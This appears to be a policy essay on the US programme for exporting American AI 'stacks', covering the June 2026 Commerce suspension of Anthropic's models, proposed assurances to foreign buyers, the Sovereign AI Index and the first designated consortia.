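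The Commerce Department sent the order as an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security called the order's breadth unprecedented. Commerce had never treated access to an AI model over the internet as an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Its export control agency had issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that access to cloud software was not an export. A foreign buyer who had studied the published rules would have had little reason to expect the order.

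On 26 June, Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic restored it for a group of US organisations. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. It did not announce that foreign customers would have any right to be notified of a future suspension.

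While the models were still offline, Chavez wrote in his newsletter that the order showed partners that any AI in an American provider's hands "can be shut off, and now may be". The order reportedly covered even the UK's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models for the British government. Chavez was not sure Commerce had meant to target foreigners, since it may mainly have wanted the models offline, but allies lost access either way.

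The harm in this case was limited because Fable 5 was only three days old and customers could go back to Anthropic's earlier models. *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (Kohli, 2026) says that businesses around the world had built their workflows on a model that disappeared overnight, but they had only three days to do so. The sudden loss of a system that hospitals had used for years would be far worse. For foreign governments, the more worrying discovery was that Commerce could cut off a model by private letter, on the same day and on untested legal grounds.

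Kerry reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU official in charge of technology sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call". A competing Japanese lab advertised its model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*). A UAE official told Axios that it was "too early to tell" what such decisions would mean for the spread of American technology (*China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*).

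### Can Washington make a credible promise?

Any clause that reassures a buyer also limits what Washington can do. Graylin and Rosenwasser oppose the controls, but they acknowledge that a model as capable as Mythos could help a hostile actor attack banks and infrastructure if its safeguards failed. If Washington had to give 60 days' notice before suspending access, attackers could use the model during that time. A workable clause would therefore need an exception for emergencies, and a buyer would want to know how narrow it was.

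Chavez accepts this limit. "An assurance is not a guarantee," he writes, because the United States should not have to supply a country that becomes an adversary or turns the technology against American interests. He says he does not know how allies would respond to that caveat. A suspension clause could narrow it by requiring officials to try milder measures before cutting off every user, unless the delay would be dangerous. In June, for example, the eventual remedy was a better filter. Rasser (2026) argues for such intermediate options in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

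Guarantees would weaken American leverage, which is another objection to them. But the threat of a cutoff is useful only while a country remains dependent, and Chavez argues that fear of being cut off encourages countries to look elsewhere. Getting other countries to believe the guarantees is a harder problem.

Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance. The Obama administration later declassified many records and added safeguards for foreigners' data, but the distrust lasted. The EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Chavez wants commitments that "outlast election cycles", but he does not say whether a law, a treaty or a contract should contain them.

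Washington could also conclude that it need not promise anything, because most countries that want the best AI cannot afford full independence and will have to buy much of it from abroad. In his 2024 study, Chavez compared the EU's supercomputing programme, at roughly $2 billion, with the more than $100 billion that four American companies had spent on AI and cloud infrastructure in six months. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the largest cloud companies' spending on AI infrastructure at about $725 billion for 2026.

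Governments may not need the best AI for every task, however. Switzerland's Apertus, a national model trained from scratch, is well behind the frontier. But the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and the adapted version beat one of Meta's Llama models at that task, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). A government can buy American AI for most purposes and keep a weaker system of its own for work that must stay confidential or continue without interruption.

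### The proposals of Scanlon and Chilukuri

Two of Chavez's CNAS colleagues, Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri, proposed more technical answers two months before the Anthropic order. In CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), they argue that the programme should offer buyers security, resilience, openness and partnership.

For security, they recommend confidential computing, which lets a model work on sensitive data without exposing the data even to the cloud provider. The health ministry's encrypted X-rays would then stay protected when they reach the model. Confidential computing costs more than ordinary cloud service, so they would use the programme's financing to cover part of the difference in areas such as health, finance and defence.

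Scanlon and Chilukuri warn governments against keeping everything at home. A fire at a data centre in Strasbourg in 2021 destroyed the data of thousands of customers who had no backup elsewhere. When Iranian strikes hit Amazon's data centres in the UAE, the country's data rules limited the use of backups abroad, and banking and payments suffered severe outages. Scanlon and Chilukuri conclude that continuity in a crisis matters more than where a server is located.

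They would also add American open-weight models to the options the programme offers and favour consortia with local partners. In Honduras, the Californian company MeetKai gained regulatory standing and access to the government by working through the state telephone company.

Scanlon and Chilukuri rely mainly on engineering and commercial arrangements, while Chavez wants commitments from Washington. They acknowledged that fears of an American "kill switch" might be overblown. The June order exposed a weakness in their plan, because confidential computing would have kept a customer's data secret but would not have kept Fable 5 working. Backups in several countries would not have helped either, because the order applied worldwide. Of their proposals, only an open-weight model on the customer's own machines would have kept a service running, though the service would probably have been less capable.

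Even that option depends on companies continuing to release such models. Chavez noted in May 2026 that Meta had judged its new Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release, and that Alibaba was signalling a more closed approach. In August he, Scanlon and Chilukuri argued that worldwide adoption of the full American stack was "neither realistic nor wise" as a goal. They urged Washington to make access to American AI "more predictable, transparent, and reliable". That recommendation brought his colleagues closer to his position on assurance.

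## Whether government packages are needed to compete with China

Stronger guarantees do little for a government that cannot afford American AI or that no American company is trying to supply. Chavez thinks the export programme could help in these places. His February 2026 Lawfare article describes governments in the Global South that want AI infrastructure but have little money and few suppliers. Chinese companies increasingly offer them cheap, ready-to-use "turnkey" systems. American companies may decide not to compete because the returns are low and the work is hard. A federal loan and help from the embassy could lead an American company to bid where none otherwise would.

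Chavez uses India as an example of a market that does not need the programme. American cloud companies already run several groups of data centres there and are building more, often with local partners. Indian companies also sell AI cloud services. An Indian bank can sign a contract to rent an American model without any help from the US government. Chavez fears that official packages would add a procedural step to such sales and politicise them. Buyers might also conclude that American AI needs the US government's approval even in a country where it already sells well. The programme's rules let a consortium propose a package for any foreign market, including ones like India.

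### Arguments for a wider programme

Chavez's test for India is whether the sales would happen anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, worries more about what companies sell and to whom. Its paper *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) argues that American companies may favour lucrative customers over strategically important ones, or sell chips to a national AI project that is likely to fail for the sake of immediate revenue. Buyers often cannot judge what AI will be worth to them, and exporters have trouble coordinating with one another and financing deals. The foundation therefore wants the government to help form consortia, negotiate with buyers and reduce the financial risk in deals with both treaty allies and important "swing states" in the Global South.

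This is a good reason to doubt that an active market will serve American interests by itself, but a weaker reason to offer bundles to allies, because an ally that wants to run its own models will buy the chips and decline the rest, whoever assembles the package.

Dean Ball, the main staff author of Trump's order, has since left government. In *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he says the programme's main purpose is to get AI data centres built in other countries. Governments do not want critical public services to depend on machines abroad, but many small national data centres cost more than a few large ones. Federal loans could cover some of the difference. Ball also thinks the American lead is temporary, so he would pay to build sooner even in some countries where companies would build eventually. That would justify support in markets that Chavez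 would leave alone, provided the programme speeds things up, but Chavez expects it to slow them down in India.

Ball sees the other layers of the stack mainly as a safeguard. Without them, American taxpayers might subsidise a data centre that then runs Chinese models, which he would consider a strategic loss. He now thinks the consortium requirement is a mistake, because American companies already find partners for foreign deals. In his simplified account of OpenAI's programme for governments, Nvidia supplies the chips, Crusoe builds the data centre, Oracle operates it and OpenAI provides the software. Ball would let each company apply on its own and choose its partners as it normally does.

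All of these plans have to share limited federal funds. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that the two federal lenders most likely to finance AI exports can commit about $305 billion over six years to projects of every kind, including energy and transport. The largest American cloud companies expect to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. In May 2026 one of the lenders, the Export-Import Bank, launched ExportAI, an initiative that the law firm Pillsbury names as a possible source of finance for designated packages. But IFP reports that the bank's leaders have signalled plans to put as much as all of its remaining $100 billion into energy and critical minerals. Loans on this scale will hardly change Microsoft's plans, but a modest guarantee could decide a contract in a poor country, so the budget suits the narrow programme that Chavez prefers.

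### Cloud services or chips

IFP would also start with contested markets and suggests Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia. It would avoid subsidising sales in the European Union, where American companies already have strong partnerships, or in the Gulf, where Washington's campaign is well under way.

For countries that are not close allies, IFP prefers American-run cloud services to sales of hardware alone. A health ministry that rents its X-ray system as a cloud service could start quickly, using an existing data centre, and pay for more capacity as more clinics join. The ministry would come to rely on the provider's tools as well as its chips, so a Chinese rival would have to match the whole service. If the ministry bought chips instead, it might wait years for a new building and then run Chinese software in it. An American cloud provider can also check its customers' identities and cut off those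 who misuse the service, but it loses that control when it ships the chips to someone else's data centre.

But the June 2026 order to Anthropic worried foreign governments because customers could be cut off. The cloud model moves risk from Washington to the buyer. IFP recommends local data centres and confidential computing for governments with sovereignty concerns, but neither prevents a cutoff.

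American export controls now favour the cloud model in Brazil and Indonesia, two of the three markets that IFP suggests. The November 2026 licence requirement in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts qualifying American companies but not local ones. A local operator that wants to own its hardware may therefore have to wait longer for chips.

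### Deals that would have happened anyway

Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil support the programme's aims but think it could get credit for sales that American companies were about to make anyway. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, published in Just Security before the first round of applications closed, they proposed a test of "additionality", meaning whether federal support changes the outcome. The first project marketed under the programme was an AI data centre in South Korea, where it is hard to see what obstacle the US government needed to remove, since the country is a close ally with a strong technology industry and existing American suppliers.

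They blame the call for proposals, which lets companies choose the target markets and names no priority countries. They want Commerce to publish a list of large, strategically important countries that might otherwise come to depend on Chinese systems. A company seeking help would have to name the obstacle blocking its deal and explain how federal support would remove it. Commerce would then check the explanation.

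IFP acknowledges a difficulty with its proposal, which is that the deals that most need government help are also the most likely to become expensive projects with too little use. Official support can make a project affordable without creating enough customers for it. As a warning, IFP cites Kenya, where Microsoft and G42's plan for a 1-gigawatt data centre has reportedly stalled.

An American government label can also put buyers off. France chose Microsoft's cloud for its national Health Data Hub, then switched to a domestic supplier after years of controversy over whether US authorities could access the data. That project had no federal branding, and Winter-Levy and Tawil expect officially labelled packages to be easier targets. This supports Chavez's concern about politicising ordinary sales, which applies to poor countries as well as rich ones.

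### What the Sovereign AI Index counts

The Sovereign AI Index, which Chavez compiles with Chilukuri and Scanlon, gives some idea of how well American technology sells without the programme. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), a guide to its methods, sets three tests for including a project:

- The government must support it through a formal instrument, such as a law or contract, and contribute money or other resources.
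- The project must treat domestic AI as a strategic asset, for reasons of security, economics or culture.
- Public funding must reach $2 million for infrastructure, or $250,000 for models and data. If the budget is secret, the researchers estimate the project's scale from other evidence, such as its hardware.

The index covers projects announced or active since December 2022. It excludes the United States and China, as well as governments' routine purchases of commercial AI services.

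The first edition, with data to January 2026, listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, and the August update listed 184 in 67 countries. Nvidia supplies chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. The updated data end in June 2026, five months before Commerce designated its first consortium, so American companies won this business without official packages.

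That supports Chavez's view of active markets. His case for helping poorer countries also has some support, because the Middle East and East Asia account for more than 80 percent of the investment that governments have disclosed. The ten countries that first entered the index in the first half of 2026 are all lower- or middle-income economies, including Cambodia, Ghana, Nepal and Paraguay. Their governments want their own AI systems but have much less to spend than Abu Dhabi.

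However, the index does not measure market share. It omits some sales of American AI, such as a ministry's subscription to an American chatbot. It counts a University of Cape Town computing centre with a grant of about $4.2 million and Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion government cloud as one project each. It also includes projects that have only been announced and may never open.

The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between the April and August editions, but this does not necessarily show growing independence, because a project can rely heavily on American technology without listing an American partner. For example, the entry for A.X K1, a large South Korean model, lists only Korean partners, even though its developers trained it on as many as 1,536 Nvidia chips.

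### Chinese models on American chips

A country that buys American chips can still choose a Chinese model to run on them. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Chavez examined the index's 50 language model projects as of January 2026. Of these, 23 disclosed that they built on existing open-weight models, and because several used more than one, there were 36 uses in total. Meta's Llama accounted for 14, the French company Mistral's models for 7, Google's Gemma for 6, Alibaba's Qwen for 5 and OpenAI's Whisper for 3. American companies' models accounted for nearly two-thirds of the uses.

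Qwen was growing fastest, though from a small base. Before 2025 it appeared in one project, in Singapore. It then gained one in each quarter of 2025, two of them in Thailand, one in Uganda and one in the UAE. The UAE project was K2-Think, the reasoning model that G42 and its university partner released a few months after Stargate UAE was announced. The Stargate campus was not yet running, so K2-Think did not use its chips. Still, the UAE had been promised a vast supply of American hardware and then based a flagship model on Chinese software, which is close to the outcome that Ball wanted the full stack to prevent.

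Chavez calculated that Chinese models could account for about a quarter of new national models by the end of 2027 if Qwen kept up its pace. By mid-2026, CNAS had found Chinese technology in the national models of six countries. Egypt had joined the four that used Qwen, and Kazakhstan had built a model with help from the Chinese company 01.AI. American models still made up three-fifths of the foreign models that countries built on. Llama's total was still 14, as in January. This suggests that its lead comes from older projects, though the two counts may not be exactly comparable.

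These figures do not measure use, because they count a model once whether thousands of nurses consult it every day or everyone has forgotten it since its launch. They also do not explain why developers chose Qwen. It may have handled Thai better, had a more convenient licence or come in a size that suited the available computers. Some governments may have wanted protection against an American cutoff. Each reason calls for a different response from Washington, and a subsidised data centre would address few of them.

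China can compete this way because a model is much easier to export than a data centre. Winter-Levy and Tawil say that a shortage of chips prevents China from offering full systems as advanced as America's. Each advanced chip that Huawei sends to Egypt is one that a Chinese company cannot use at home. Alibaba needs many chips to train Qwen, but any number of governments can then download the model and run it on Nvidia chips they already own. Alibaba cannot switch off a downloaded copy, which makes Qwen attractive to governments that worry about losing access.

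The chip shortage still matters to China's model makers, because they need computing power to train new versions and to run services for foreign customers. Free downloads bring in no licence fees, and Alibaba has signalled that it may release less. The United States remains far ahead in hardware, and CNAS finds it hard to imagine any national computing project outside China doing without American technology in the near term. However, IFP sees an opening for China in smaller markets, where a modest number of chips may be enough if they come with other digital infrastructure.

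An American package with cheap finance could compete with a Chinese bundle of that kind. But it would do little against Qwen, which is free to download and can run on the package's own hardware if the buyer controls that hardware. To compete with Qwen, the United States needs good models that governments can download and keep. The programme can promote such models but cannot make Meta or anyone else release them.

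### The first 33 consortia

Commerce named its first consortia on 16 November 2026, about two months later than its timetable implied. It chose 33 packages from 78 applications. Several companies lead more than one consortium, so the list has only 19 anchor companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to IANS.

Salesforce, which sells business software, also leads a consortium. In *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, Stan (2026) describes its package, which combines the company's cloud and data tools with its own and other companies' models. Customers use the models through Salesforce's platform for AI agents. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The programme might help it win customers in new countries, or it might equally put an official label on products that existing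 customers would have bought anyway.

The on-demand route, which Commerce scheduled to open on 30 November, fits the critics' advice better than the standing packages do. Each application starts from a particular foreign deal, so Commerce can ask what is holding up the sale. Winter-Levy and Tawil had urged Commerce to favour this route unless it gave the standing packages a clearer strategy.

The largest chip deal of that month came through another channel. On 23 November, Commerce agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, with up to 100,000 for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 for American-operated data centres in Qatar. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes the deal as an agreement between governments and does not mention the export programme or any designated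 consortium. Qatar is also a rich Gulf state, the kind of customer that IFP thought needed no further subsidy.

### How to recognise a new sale

The U.S. Department of Commerce tends to count the deals it has supported. In October 2026, it said in *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) that its advocacy had won American companies more than $383 billion in contracts across all industries since January 2025. That total does not separate contracts that depended on official help from those companies would have won without it, so a similar total for AI packages would not settle the argument between Chavez and the programme's supporters.

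Better evidence would come from before the sale. Suppose Ghana's government has a Chinese offer for a small data centre, and an American company cannot match it because no bank will lend on affordable terms. The Export-Import Bank then guarantees a loan, and the American company wins. If the company had reported the financing problem when it applied, Commerce would have good grounds to say that the programme caused the sale. That claim would be much weaker if the company had already been selling to Ghana's government for years.

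Commerce could also compare the 33 designated packages with the 45 applications that did not make the first list. If both groups won contracts in similar countries at similar rates, designation would seem to add little. The comparison would need care because Commerce may have picked the companies most likely to succeed anyway.

IFP suggests tracking projects after the contracts are signed, including how soon a data centre opens, how much of its capacity customers use, whether they renew, and how much private money federal finance attracts. These measures would reveal an expensive project that few customers use, but they could not show whether a busy data centre in South Korea would have been just as busy without the programme. Three weeks after the first designations, it was too early to collect any of this evidence.

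Even if the programme causes a sale, total American exports may not increase. CNAS researchers describe chip production in 2026 as a "binding constraint" on building data centres. If Nvidia can sell every chip it gets, a package for Ghana uses chips that another customer would have bought. The programme would then change which countries get American AI, as the Foundation for American Innovation wants, but would add little to the revenue that the White House promised at home.
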